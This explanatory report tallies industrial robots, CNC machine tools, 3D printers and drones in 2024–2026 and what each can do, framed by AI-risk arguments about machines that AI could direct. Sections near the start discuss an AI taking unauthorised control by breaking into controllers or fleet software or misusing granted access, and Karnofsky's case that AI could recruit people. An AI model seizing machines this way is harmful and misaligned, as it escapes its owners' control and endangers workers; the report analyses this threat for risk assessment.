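# Robots, automated factories, vehicles and drones that AI could direct: how many there were in 2024–2026, what they could do and how fast they grew

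## What counts as a machine AI could direct, and how such machines are counted

Software already controls many machines that do physical work. Robot arms weld car bodies and stack boxes, wheeled platforms carry shelves around warehouses, ore trains run without drivers, and drones lower parcels into gardens. Most of them run control programs that people wrote or taught them, with no AI model involved. Changing the software changes what any of these machines does. A *directable machine* is one whose physical actions software can command, whether or not an AI system commands it today.

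Factory robots are the class with the longest statistical record. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), put the number of industrial robots in use at 5 million at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The IFR is the robot industry's trade body, and its yearly *World Robotics* volumes are the source of most global robot figures in the press. Its total covers only industrial robots. Figures for the other classes have to be pieced together from company reports, government registers and other trade statistics, which don't count the same kind of thing.

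The counts in this report are meant to show which existing machines an AI system could use to do work in the physical world. Some writers on AI risk are interested in this because they expect robots to matter a great deal. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do the thinking, robots that build more robots could make physical production grow far faster than it ever has. They expect AI to direct human workers first and robot-run factories to come later, so the starting stock of robots affects how long people stay necessary. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems without bodies could recruit people to act for them, and if he is right, a low robot count is less reassuring than it seems.

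### Two ways of coming to direct a machine

A machine's owner can have an AI system direct it, as when a manufacturer lets a model plan the movements of its robot arms. An AI system can also gain control without permission, by breaking into the controller or the fleet software, or by misusing access it was given for another purpose.

A count of machines means different things depending on whether their owners hand them to an AI or an intruder tries to take them over. If the owners hand them over, a thousand robot arms in separate workshops, each with its own controller, count for as much capacity as a thousand warehouse robots that all take orders from one program, though the workshops take longer to set up. An intruder would have to break into only one program to control the warehouse robots, but would have to break into each arm's controller separately and couldn't remotely reach any arm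 that has no outside connection.

When the owner has assigned the AI to run a machine, staff load the parts, clear jams and replace worn cables, so a machine that needs help every two hours is still useful. If the AI takes control without authorisation, the same staff can stop feeding the machine or switch it off. The figure of 5 million is therefore roughly an upper limit on the industrial robots that owners could hand over to AI. Nearly all of them presumably already do a job that somebody would have to give up. The figure is of little use for estimating how many robots an AI could control without authorisation until one knows how they are connected.

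### Five questions for every class of machine

A count becomes informative only together with some facts about the machines. Five questions bring out the ones that matter here:

1. How many work today, as opposed to how many someone has sold or promised?
2. What tasks can they do with the tools they now carry?
3. What network reaches them?
4. How long do they run unattended, before a person must load, repair, clean or rescue them?
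5. Whose approval does a command need?

Welding and soldering robots, such as the welding arms on car-body lines, made up 16% of the robots installed worldwide in 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, which draws on IFR data. That is a little under 100,000 machines. If the share were the same across the whole stock, there would be about 800,000 of them, but the share among older robots may well differ.

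*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) takes its definitions of "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" from the international standard. An arm is reprogrammable if its motions can be changed without physical alteration, and multipurpose if it can be adapted to a different application with physical alteration. The tool at the end of the arm does not count as part of it. New software can therefore send a welding torch along a different seam, but before the arm can pick up boxes, someone has to replace the torch with a gripper, unless the cell has an automatic tool changer.

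The arm's controller is typically connected to the plant's own network. Factories differ in whether a command from outside can reach it. The IFR sorts robots by mechanical type, country, industry and application, but not by network connection. The arm works until it runs out of parts, welding wire or shielding gas, or until the torch clogs. Plant engineers release its programs, and a safety circuit should stop it when someone opens the gate, regardless of the program.

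Counts of delivery drones have to come from operators and aviation authorities, because the IFR's service-robot statistics generally leave out aircraft. A delivery drone can carry a small load between two points and release it. It normally has a radio or mobile-phone link to the operator's dispatch software, so it can already be directed remotely. It flies for one battery charge, after which a person or an automated dock must recharge and reload it. A flight needs the operator's dispatch order and, under most aviation rules, the authority's permission. The permission requirement binds an operator who puts an AI in charge, but it does not by itself stop a hijacked drone from flying.

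### What the word "robot" covers

Most published robot counts use the definitions in ISO 8373:2021, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. An *industrial robot* is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes (directions in which it can slide or turn), used in industrial automation. A *service robot* does useful tasks for people or equipment. The 2021 edition dropped an earlier condition that service robots work outside industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) kept sorting machines by application and mechanical form because, as Müller explains, the new wording leaves it unclear what an "industrial environment" is. In its statistics, a wheeled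 robot that moves pallets around a car plant is a service robot, because such robots usually have neither three axes nor any means of handling objects.

The standard classifies machines by their own autonomy, which is an awkward test for whether AI could direct them. The service-robot volume of *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025) notes that an automated guided vehicle, which follows markers or outside commands, is only a "robotic device" because it cannot choose its own path. The same applies to a manipulator under teleoperation, where a person controls the movements remotely in real time. Yet a vehicle that goes wherever an outside command sends it is about as easy to direct as a machine can be, although one that follows tape on the floor can go only where the tape goes. A machine built for teleoperation also already accepts movement commands over a link, and software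 could in principle send those commands instead of a person.

The IFR's industrial count also omits "dedicated" robots, which are controlled by the machine they serve. Müller's list includes equipment that loads machine tools, assembles circuit boards or handles chips, and automated storage and retrieval systems. Robots that handle silicon wafers are counted because they have their own controllers. The service-robot volume excludes military machines, self-driving passenger vehicles and nearly all drones. Some of these exclusions reflect the IFR's remit more than engineering. Müller and colleagues write that the IFR promotes peaceful uses of robots and does not represent the car industry. That is a good reason for a trade body, but it leaves several of the machines of most interest to this report out of the best-known robot statistics.

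### Stocks, flows and promises

*Operational stock* is the estimated number of machines in working use at a given date. *Installations* are machines put into use during a period, and *shipments* are machines sent to buyers. The IFR asks suppliers for installations but accepts shipments, because suppliers often know only what they shipped. The two figures differ when a robot is in transit at the end of the year or still in the workshop of a system integrator (a firm that builds robots into complete production cells), or when a reseller exports it without the producer's knowledge. *Registrations* are entries in an official register, the usual source of counts for cars and many drones. An entry can stay on the register after the machine is no longer in use, and where the law requires owners to register instead of individual drones, one entry can cover several drones.

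A *target* is what a company says it will build, and a *forecast* is what somebody expects to happen. Neither is a count of existing machines, though articles present both beside real counts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecast 575,000 robot installations for 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026). The actual number was about 603,000, according to *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* ("Five million robots already work in factories around the world"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Таралеж that cites Euronews. The forecast was only about 5% too low, but it was made late in the year it covered. The IFR now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, and the 2029 figure deserves much less trust. Newer machines have no steady trend on which to base a forecast. Таралеж cites a Bank of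 America forecast that around 90,000 humanoid robots will be delivered in 2026, while the IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025.

Counts for past years also change. In June 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 38,000 robot installations in the United States for 2025. By September the figure was almost 38,500, which raised growth for the year from 11% to 12%.

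### The stock formula, and a check on it

Any stock of machines follows the same bookkeeping:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the end of the previous year + installations − withdrawals

Suppliers report installations, but there is no such source for withdrawals. According to Müller, the IFR therefore assumes that a robot serves for 12 years and then immediately leaves the stock. The stock is thus the sum of the last 12 years' installations, except in Japan, where the Japanese robot association calculates its own figure.

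Readers can check whether the published numbers fit this rule. Müller gives a stock of 4,663,773 at the end of 2024 and 542,076 installations during that year. Таралеж gives a less rounded figure of 5.08 million for the end of 2025, and the trade publication The Robot Report gives the stock at the end of 2023. If the rule holds, the robots that left the stock in 2025 should be those installed in 2013, which the IFR's report at the time put at about 178,000.

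| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 4,281,585 | 4,663,773 |
| Installations during the year | 542,076 | about 603,000 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 4,663,773 | about 5,080,000 |
| Implied withdrawals | 159,888 | about 187,000 |
| Installations 12 years earlier, as first published | about 159,000 | about 178,000 |

The match for 2024 is very close. For 2025 the gap is about 9,000 robots, or 5%. Rounding in the 5.08 million figure could explain up to 5,000 of that, and Japan's separate method or later corrections to the 2013 figure could explain the rest.

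The 187,000 robots subtracted from the stock in 2025 are an earlier year's sales, not a count of robots scrapped, so the check confirms only the arithmetic. Installations rose by only 0.1% in 2024, but the stock grew by 8.9% because the robots removed from the count that year dated from 2012, when the industry sold less than a third as many.

Müller acknowledges that the 12-year average working life is uncertain. A pilot study in 2000 by the IFR and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe suggested that the true average might be nearer 15 years. Tax rules use shorter periods, with depreciation over five years in the United States and five or six in Germany, but these probably understate working life because firms refurbish robots. Cheap robots, a recent trend, may last less than five years.

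The table gives a rough idea of how much the estimated stock depends on the assumed service life. A life of 14 years would restore the roughly 347,000 robots that the formula removed in 2024 and 2025, raising the stock to about 5.4 million. A life of five years for every robot, which nobody proposes, would cut it to roughly 2.7 million. The real stock is probably much closer to the upper figure. But the formula will count a cheap arm installed in 2025 until 2037, so if cheap robots continue to gain market share, the published stock will increasingly exceed the real one.

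### Where counts go wrong

The counting rules in each of the IFR's two volumes make sense on their own, but adding the volumes together counts some machines twice. When a wheeled platform carries a robot arm, the industrial statistics include the arm and the service statistics include the platform. A robot bartender with an industrial arm appears in both. Analysts also double count when they add a manufacturer's shipments to the fleet of the customer who bought them.

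The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reports almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025. According to a note at the end of the release, the data come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and the IFR does not project them to the whole industry. The IFR strongly discourages comparing one edition with another, so the sales in a decade of editions can't be added up to estimate the stock of robots. The growth rate is somewhat more reliable. For the previous edition, Müller and colleagues asked suppliers for two years of sales in a single survey, so the figures for both years came from the same set of responses.

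A zero in the IFR's tables can also mean that the IFR withheld the figure. To protect company secrets, it publishes no figure based on fewer than four non-zero reports. In Müller's example, only three companies supplied data on metal-casting robots in a country, so the IFR moves those robots to an "unspecified" class and the table shows a zero for metal casting.

Company claims are harder to correct, because there is often no independent figure to check them against. A cumulative production figure includes every unit that has since broken. A sold machine may also be doing no production work. Таралеж reports that some of the humanoids counted by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) were used to collect training data for AI models, and carmakers that test humanoids typically have fewer than ten. The definition of a robot can affect a total more than any of these problems. The IFR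 counted 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mostly household machines such as floor cleaners and lawn mowers, so a total for "robots" that includes them is mainly a count of small domestic appliances.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. For 2024, Müller gave 177 for the world and 567 for China, which ranked third. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (April 2026) corrected these figures to 132 for the world and 166 for China, which fell to 22nd. China's figure dropped because its statistics bureau had issued new employment data, not because it had fewer robots. Dividing China's robot stock by the two densities suggests that the manufacturing workforce used in the calculation rose from about 36 million people to about 122 million.

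*Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) gives a robot density for 2025 of 152 for the world and 193 for China. Comparing the world figure with the 177 first published for 2024 would wrongly suggest that factories became 14% less automated in a year when the stock of robots grew by 9%.

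## Industrial robots in factories

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the roughly 603,000 installed worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics. It also accounted for nearly all of the growth in installations since 2024. Installations in the rest of the world barely changed, from about 247,000 in 2024 to about 249,000 in 2025.

| | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change | In use at the end of 2024 |
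|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 542,076 | about 603,000 | +11% | 4,663,773 |
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% | about 2,030,000 |
| United States | about 34,000 | almost 38,500 | +12% | about 390,000 |
| Japan | about 45,000 | 36,219 | −19% | about 450,000 |
| South Korea | about 30,500 | about 30,000 | −1% | about 390,000 |
| Germany | about 27,000 | 24,800 | −8% | about 280,000 |
| European Union | about 68,000 | 60,500 | −11% | – |

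The national stocks in the last column are the world total multiplied by Müller's country shares. The 2024 installations for the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union are approximate because they are calculated from the 2025 figures and the percentage changes. The EU figures for 2025 come from the Romanian news site DCNews.

China had at most 2.38 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, nearly 47% of the world's 5.08 million. That figure adds the year's installations to the 2024 stock without subtracting withdrawals. Chinese makers supply more than half of the new robots in China and installed 195,000 there in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* put their share of the home market at 57% in 2024, against about 28% over the previous decade. The share slipped to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers grew faster, by 27%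 against 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The maker normally supplies the controller and its software along with the arm, so Chinese firms increasingly write the software that moves the robots in China's factories.

A region's stock of robots can grow even when installations fall. DCNews reports that the EU's stock reached 712,000 in 2025, up from 390,000 in 2015, even though installations fell by 11%. *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* ("The world breaks a robotisation record; Poland has reversed an unfavourable trend"), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Europe as a whole installed 73,000 robots, 14% fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since 2020. In Japan, where installations also fell, the IFR expects slight growth but no major recovery soon.

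### What the robots do, and for whom

About 59% of the robots installed in 2025, or roughly 356,000, were for handling and machine tending, according to Yeni Şafak. These robots pick things up, stack them, or load and unload other machines. Another 16% were for welding and soldering. The remaining quarter presumably includes robots for assembly, painting, gluing and cutting, along with robots whose use the suppliers did not report.

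These are shares of the robots installed in one year, and the shares for all robots in use may be different. The International Federation of Robotics also breaks down the robots in use by application and industry, but it publishes those figures in its paid report, so the press nearly always reports shares of one year's installations.

The mix of industries buying robots has changed a lot within the working life of the robots now in use. Rzeczpospolita reports that the car industry's share of new robots fell from 38% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, while the share of "general industry", a group in which metal and machinery firms weigh heavily, rose from 26% to 53%. *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (Popa, 2026) reproduces an IFR chart showing 254,000 installations worldwide in 2015. Applying the shares to the totals for each year suggests that the car industry's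 purchases rose from about 97,000 robots in 2015 to about 139,000 in 2025, and general industry's from about 66,000 to about 320,000. Electronics probably accounts for most of the remaining 24% or so in 2025, since it had about that share in 2024. Müller counted 128,899 new robots in electronics that year and 126,088 in the car industry.

If the car industry's share of new robots stayed between 23% and 38% in every year since 2014, carmakers and their suppliers own roughly 1.2 to 1.9 million of the robots now in use. The number is probably in the lower half of that range, because more robots were installed in recent years, when the share was low.

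National figures for 2025, again all installations, differ widely:

- In China, electronics firms installed 96,400 robots (27% of the national total), carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua.
- In the United States, the car industry installed 13,500 of a preliminary 38,000, as the electronics trade site I-Connect007 reports. Food, metal and machinery, and electronics took about 3,000 each.
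- In Germany, the car industry installed 5,800, or 23%, down from 40% in 2020. Metalworking took 5,300 and chemicals and plastics 3,000, according to B&I's *International Federation of Robotics*.

Installations in smaller industries vary too much from year to year to show how the stock of robots is changing. Popa reports that installations in China's food and drink industry fell by 37% in 2025 after rising by 86% in 2024, and that those in textiles fell by 92%. In Brazil, the car industry more than tripled its installations to almost 2,100, which the International Federation of Robotics attributes mostly to investment by Chinese carmakers.

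Knowing which industry bought a robot arm also gives some idea of what the arm can do. Car-body plants mainly need large arms that can move a heavy tool or a door panel a few metres. Electronics plants mostly use small, fast arms that lift a few kilograms. Neither kind of arm can simply take over the other's work, whatever software it runs.

### How an arm works in its cell

In a factory, a robot arm is part of a *cell*, a work area laid out for one task or a few similar ones. The arm's controller is a cabinet containing a computer and the motor drives. Many times a second, the computer calculates where each joint should be, and the drives supply the motors with the current to move it there. Sensors on the motors measure the actual joint angles, and with this feedback a typical arm can return to the same point within about a tenth of a millimetre. But the sensors measure only the arm, so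 they give the controller no information about whether a part is in front of the arm.

The robot's program is mostly a list of points. To teach a point, a programmer steers the arm to the right place with a handheld panel, the *teach pendant*, and saves the position. Each line sets the path to the next point, the speed, and any action on arrival, such as closing the gripper. Engineers also write programs in simulation from drawings of the cell, but they usually have to correct some points on the real arm because real cells differ from their drawings by a few millimetres.

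A program like this works only if every part is in the same position as the first. Factories ensure this with fixtures, which are frames with pins and clamps that force each part, such as a sheet-metal panel, into place. The gripper or other tool at the end of the arm usually suits one part or a narrow range of parts. A robot cell's ability to do a task therefore depends largely on its fixtures and tools, and reprogramming the arm doesn't adapt them to a new task.

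An industrial computer called a line controller normally coordinates the arm with the other machines on the line. At a welding station, for example, a sensor detects that a car body has arrived. The line controller closes the clamps, checks that they are shut, and sends the arm a program number and a start signal. When the arm signals that it has finished, the line controller opens the clamps and moves the body on. Software with access only to the line controller can usually start and stop the arm and choose among its stored programs. To make the arm perform a movement that nobody has programmed, the software needs access to the arm's own controller.

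A fence with a safety switch on its gate keeps people out while the arm runs at full speed. A programmer working inside the fence holds down a switch on the handheld control pendant. In that mode, ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second.

### Giving a welding arm another job

A robot arm that spot-welds car bodies uses heavy, copper-tipped tongs to squeeze two metal sheets together and pass a strong current through them. It can switch to another car model in a moment if the plant already builds that model, because the line controller only has to call up another program. Moving a few welds by some centimetres requires setting new weld points and testing them. The owner might instead want the arm to stack cartons on pallets.

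| What has to change | Possible from a distance? | Work on site |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's old duties | Partly: engineers can give its welds to neighbouring arms | Check the welds on real bodies |
| Tool | No, unless the cell has a tool changer and a suitable gripper | Remove the tongs, power cable and cooling hoses; fit a gripper and its air supply |
| Tool data, such as weight and tip position | Mostly | Calibrate the new tool |
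| Supply of parts | No | Remove the clamps; install a conveyor and a place for pallets |
| Sensors | No | Mount, wire and calibrate a camera, if cartons arrive in varying positions |
| Arm program | Yes, in simulation | Correct the points; run it slowly first |
| Line controller program | Yes, if the plant allows remote access | Test the signals between machines |
| Safety | Only the paperwork | Adjust the fence and speed limits; test every stop |

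AI that writes good robot programs would shorten three of these jobs: the tool data, the arm program and the line controller program. Programming is a large part of the cost of a new cell, so this would save money. The International Federation of Robotics says easier programming and system integration have already brought in new kinds of customer. But the conversion would still need a fitter, an electrician and someone who can sign off the safety of the cell, probably for days. If the arm also has to move to another hall, a crew must unbolt it, lift it and anchor it again.

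Handling robots are closer to general-purpose machines because they already have grippers. Many could be reprogrammed to stack goods in a new pattern or lift a similar part. But a frame of suction cups shaped for windscreens can't pick up gearboxes, and no public statistics separate adaptable grippers from specialised ones.

An owner who puts an AI system in charge of a plant can have staff do everything in the last column. Someone who breaks into the plant's software can only act remotely. They can stop a line, spoil parts or drive an arm into its own fixture, but they can't turn a welding station into a packing station.

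### Networks, cameras and the sense of touch

Robot arms can be "networked" to different degrees. Nearly every production arm exchanges signals with a line controller or a neighbouring machine. Fewer are also on a plant-wide network, which engineers use to back up programs and watch for faults. Fewer still, presumably, have an outside connection, for example so that the maker can diagnose faults remotely. The IFR's statistics don't show how many arms are in each group. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes the merging of office computing with factory control as an accelerating trend but gives no figure for it. Any figure for the share of the 5 million robots that can be reached over the internet is therefore a guess.

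The number of arms with cameras is no better documented. Taught points and fixtures let an arm work without a camera, and most spot-welding arms probably do. An arm that picks jumbled parts out of a bin needs a camera or some other 3D sensor. This gap matters more for AI than the others because a model that steers by camera images can't control an arm until someone mounts a camera on or near it. The International Federation of Robotics lists machine vision and sensing among the advances that are expanding what robots can do. Popa notes that the federation's president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, so its statements about trends deserve less weight than its counts.

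The number of *collaborative robots*, or cobots, gives a partial count of arms with force sensing, because cobots depend on it. A cobot is an industrial arm designed to work near people. It limits its speed and force, and it stops when its sensors or motor currents indicate that it has hit something. The label describes the arm and doesn't mean the whole cell is safe. For example, a cobot that handles blades still needs a fence.

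Cobots made up close to 12% of installations in 2024 and about 10.5% in 2023, according to Inzonex, which compiles other organisations' statistics. That would be about 65,000 machines in 2024 and 57,000 in 2023. If all of them were still working at the end of 2024, cobots were at least 2.6% of the stock. If their share of installations was never higher in earlier years, they were at most 12% of the stock, or about 560,000 machines. The real share is probably well below 12%, since cobots were rare when the oldest robots in the stock were new. Some conventional arms also have force sensors at the wrist, for polishing or fitting parts together, but the cobot figures exclude them.

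### Why China's robot density fell from 567 to 166

The employment data that lowered China's robot density for 2024 also changed other countries' rankings and, it seems, the world average. The table shows the original densities, the revised ones and those for 2025.

| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2024, as published in 2025 | 2024, as published in April 2026 | 2025, as published in November 2026 |
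|---|---|---|---|
| World | 177 | 132 | 152 |
| China | 567 | 166 | 193 |
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 446 | 452 |

The revision added about 86 million people to the Chinese workforce implied by the densities, which explains nearly all of the drop in the world average. With a stock of 4,663,773 robots, the old world density of 177 implies 264 million manufacturing employees, while the new density of 132 implies 353 million, or about 90 million more. Excluding China, the world's density barely changed, from about 116 on the old figures to 114 on the new ones.

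The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says its latest robot density figure for China uses employment data from the National Economic Census. A census covers small workshops and rural firms that a regular survey of larger employers can miss. If the IFR's earlier figures relied on such a survey, the change would produce a gap of this size, but its releases do not name the earlier source.

China's fall in the ranking left it sixth in Asia, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and was alone enough to move Germany and Japan up one place each. The United States ranked eighth, up two places from the year before according to I-Connect007, and China's fall probably accounts for one of them. China's robot density still grew rapidly under the revised figures. The International Federation of Robotics' *Roboterdichte* (2026), the German version of the November release, puts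 the increase from 2020 to 2025 at 147%, which means that the recalculated figure for 2020 was only about 78.

The world average robot density rose by 15% between the revised 2024 figure and the 2025 one, while the stock of robots rose by 9%. The regional averages rose by less: 10% in Asia, 5% in North America and, as Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* ("Italian factories have more robots than the EU average") reports, 4% in the European Union. A world average can't rise faster than the averages of the regions that make up nearly all of it unless their weights change. The 2025 figure implies a world manufacturing workforce of about 334 million, 19 million fewer than the revised 2024 figure does. A real loss of that size in one year is hard to believe, so the IFR probably revised its employment data again or changed the set of countries in the average.

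South Korea's fall from 1,220 to 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees seems to reflect another change in the employee count. If that count had stayed the same, South Korea would have had to retire about 80,000 robots in 2025, and it installs only about 30,000 a year. It still has the highest density, with one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, against one for every 52 in China. But the total number of robots is the relevant comparison for how many machines an AI system could direct, and China has about five times as many as South Korea.

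## Machine tools, industrial 3D printers and unattended factories

Many robot arms are used only to feed a machine tool, a machine that shapes metal. According to CECIMO (2019), the European association of machine tool makers, these tools vary enormously. Most either cut a shape out of a sheet or block, for example by milling or grinding, or press and bend the metal into shape. Under *computer numerical control* (CNC), a computer moves the cutter or the workpiece along programmed paths.

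### From a design file to a cut part

A design file describes a part as a set of exact surfaces. A programmer opens it in computer-aided manufacturing software and decides which operations will make each hole, slot and pocket, in what order, with which cutters and at what speed. The programmer also chooses which sides to cut from, because an ordinary three-axis milling machine can reach the part only from above. Each additional side needs another *set-up*, in which someone turns the part over and clamps it again.

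The software then computes the tool paths, which keep the cutter at the right distance from the finished surface. A last step translates them into G-code, a long list of commands such as "move in a straight line to this point at this speed". The machine's controller reads the list and drives the motors accordingly, much as a robot's controller does.

A machine tool can make far more kinds of object than a robot arm because its cutter, unlike a gripper, doesn't have to match the part. The same 10-millimetre cutter can make a bracket and then a pump housing, because a file sets the cutter's path, which determines the shape. A milling machine therefore needs only new software to make a new product, provided that the right cutters and a suitable block of metal are already inside. The machine is also much stiffer than an arm, so it can cut steel to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

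### How many machine tools there are

No good world count of machine tools in use exists, so estimates have to start from yearly production. China made about 870,000 metal-cutting machine tools in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*. A Chinese review of the industry, *我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* ("Ten years of China's high-end machine-tool and robot industries: review and outlook"), also reports 179,000 metal-forming machines. The two sources give nearly the same output of metal-cutting machines but different growth rates, 9.7% and 24.9%, so they must be comparing 2025 with different figures for 2024, about 790,000 and 695,000 machines.

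Trade statistics count some small machines as machine tools. Soochow Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, calculates from customs data that the machines China exports have averaged $271–357 each since 2020, against $60,000–101,000 for those it imports. The official output seems to consist mostly of larger machines. The Chinese review values China's 2024 production at $27.3 billion, about a third of the world total, or roughly $30,000 per machine.

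Production in the rest of the world was therefore worth about $55 billion. At the prices China pays for imports, that would be 0.5 to 0.9 million machines, bringing world output in 2024 to between 1.4 and 1.9 million. If output were constant and machine tools lasted 15 years (a common assumption), 21 to 28 million would be in use, though many last much longer.

A large share of machine tools are hand-operated, and no software can direct them. Fraunhofer (2012), the German research organisation, estimated that the European Union had 3.5 million metalworking machine tools, of which 750,000, or 21%, had computer numerical control (CNC). The CNC share among new machines must be higher, because that total included manual machines from earlier decades.

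The number of controllers made offers a separate check. FANUC (2022), a Japanese maker of CNC controls and robots, had made 2 million controls by 2007, 3 million by 2013, 4 million by 2018 and 5 million by February 2022. If it kept up that pace, it made about 3.5 million in the 15 years to the end of 2025. (Its stated capacity is higher: FANUC gives 36,500 controls a month, or 438,000 a year, well above the 250,000 to 300,000 a year that the last two milestones imply.)

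| Method | Arithmetic | CNC machine tools in use |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly production | 1.4–1.9 million × a CNC share of one third to one half × 15 years | 7–14 million |
| FANUC controls, 15-year life | 3.5 million ÷ a market share of one half to one third | 7–10.5 million |
| FANUC controls, 25-year life | 4.8 million ÷ the same market share | 10–14 million |
| European stock, scaled up | 750,000, doubled since 2012 ÷ one fifth of the world's machines | 7.5 million |

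The CNC share, FANUC's market share and both European adjustments are assumptions, so the agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks. A range of 7 to 14 million seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely because some controls go into other kinds of machine. Even 7 million would exceed the 5 million industrial robots.

New machine tools are also less concentrated in China than new robots, at least by value. China bought around 32% of them in 2025, the United States 14%, Germany 5.7% and India 5.4%, according to VDW, the German machine-tool builders' association. China made about 90,000 metal-cutting machines in June 2026, 18.1% more than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*.

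### Industrial printers

A 3D printer builds a part up in layers instead of cutting it out. Software first slices the design into these layers, which are often thinner than a tenth of a millimetre. In the most common type of industrial metal printer, a blade spreads a layer of powder and a laser melts it in the shape of the part's cross-section. The platform then sinks by one layer, and the cycle repeats for hours or days. Polymer printers fuse powder in a similar way, harden liquid resin with light, or lay down molten plastic filament.

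Printers can make shapes that no cutting tool could, such as curved cooling channels inside a solid block, and they need no clamps. But people still have to dig the part out of the powder, saw it off its base plate and cut away the supports. Metal parts often then go through a furnace and onto a machine tool, which cuts the surfaces that have to fit other parts.

The 3D printing industry's yearly survey, the *Wohlers Report*, measures revenue rather than the number of printers. The 2026 edition puts worldwide revenue at $24.2 billion in 2025, up 10.9%, according to a summary by its publisher, ASTM (2026). Printing services brought in 48% of that, and the sale and servicing of printers 26%, or about $6.3 billion. If an industrial printer costs at least $100,000, a common dividing line, $6.3 billion could have bought at most 63,000 of them. Ten years of sales at that rate would give 630,000.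 The true stock must be well below that, because the $6.3 billion also covers servicing and cheaper printers. Industrial printers are therefore probably less than a tenth as numerous as CNC machine tools.

Owners are using their printers more heavily. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that revenue from printing services grew by 15.5% in 2025, while machine sales grew by only 3.6%. According to 3D Printing Industry, shipments of printers under $2,500 surged, while industrial systems had returned to modest growth by the third quarter and midrange shipments were down 13%. Mahdi Jamshid of Wohlers Associates, quoted by UL Prospector, thinks the cheap desktop machines may explain an 18.5% rise in sales of plastic filament. Any count of "3D printers" that includes these desktop machines consists mostly of hobby and office equipment.

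### One part, from order to shipment

Suppose a workshop gets an order for fifty aluminium pump housings. The cutting needs nobody, but most of the steps around it do.

| Step | Ordinary CNC workshop | With a pallet changer or a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A programmer plans and simulates the job | No change |
| Stock | Someone saws the blanks and brings them over | A robot takes blanks from a rack that someone has filled |
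| Fixturing | An operator clamps each blank | Pallets: the operator clamps many in advance. Robot: it loads a vice that closes by itself |
| Tools | An operator mounts and measures the cutters; the machine swaps them during the job | Someone still replaces worn cutters |
| Second side | The operator turns the part over and clamps it again | A robot can do it if the shape is easy to grip |
| Chips | A conveyor removes most; the operator clears tangles and empties the bin | Little change |
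| Inspection | A probe in the machine checks some sizes; a person measures the rest | A robot can carry parts to a measuring machine |
| Finishing | A person removes sharp edges and washes the part | A robot can do it for large batches |
| Shipping | A person packs the parts | Little change |

With a pallet changer, the operator still clamps every part but can do it all during the day. Twelve pallets with forty minutes of cutting each will keep a machine busy for eight hours. A robot takes over the loading, but someone has to prepare its gripper and vice for each new part, which is hardly worthwhile for a batch of three. Seisanzai Japan reports that at the Japanese machine-tool maker Okuma, operators make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized batches at night.

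Many parts must be turned over between set-ups, which limits unattended milling. *MillBill* (2026), a preprint by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University and other institutions, describes an AI agent that plans milling jobs. For 100 parts from a public design library, the agent planned 430 set-ups, and 90 of the parts needed more than one. Five-axis machines need fewer set-ups, but a three-axis machine running overnight with only a pallet changer can finish just one side of most such parts.

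Stored pallets also limit what an intruder could make. Someone who broke into the controller at night could cut only parts that fit inside the blanks already clamped to the pallets, using the cutters already in the machine.

### Factories that run in the dark

FANUC has automated much of its production, but people still do some of the assembly. The company has long had a reputation for factories without people, and in 2021 it claimed a capacity of 11,000 robots a month in "fully automated factories". According to *Introduction of Factories*, FANUC's tour of its plants, robots handle all production of servo amplifiers, the electronics that power motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. The machining halls can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Workers and collaborative robots share the assembly of spindles, and of heavy parts for moulding and wire-cutting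 machines.

Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that "only a handful of people" work at some of the company's factories. FANUC had more than 4,000 robots in its own plants, and most of the staff were engineers who got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

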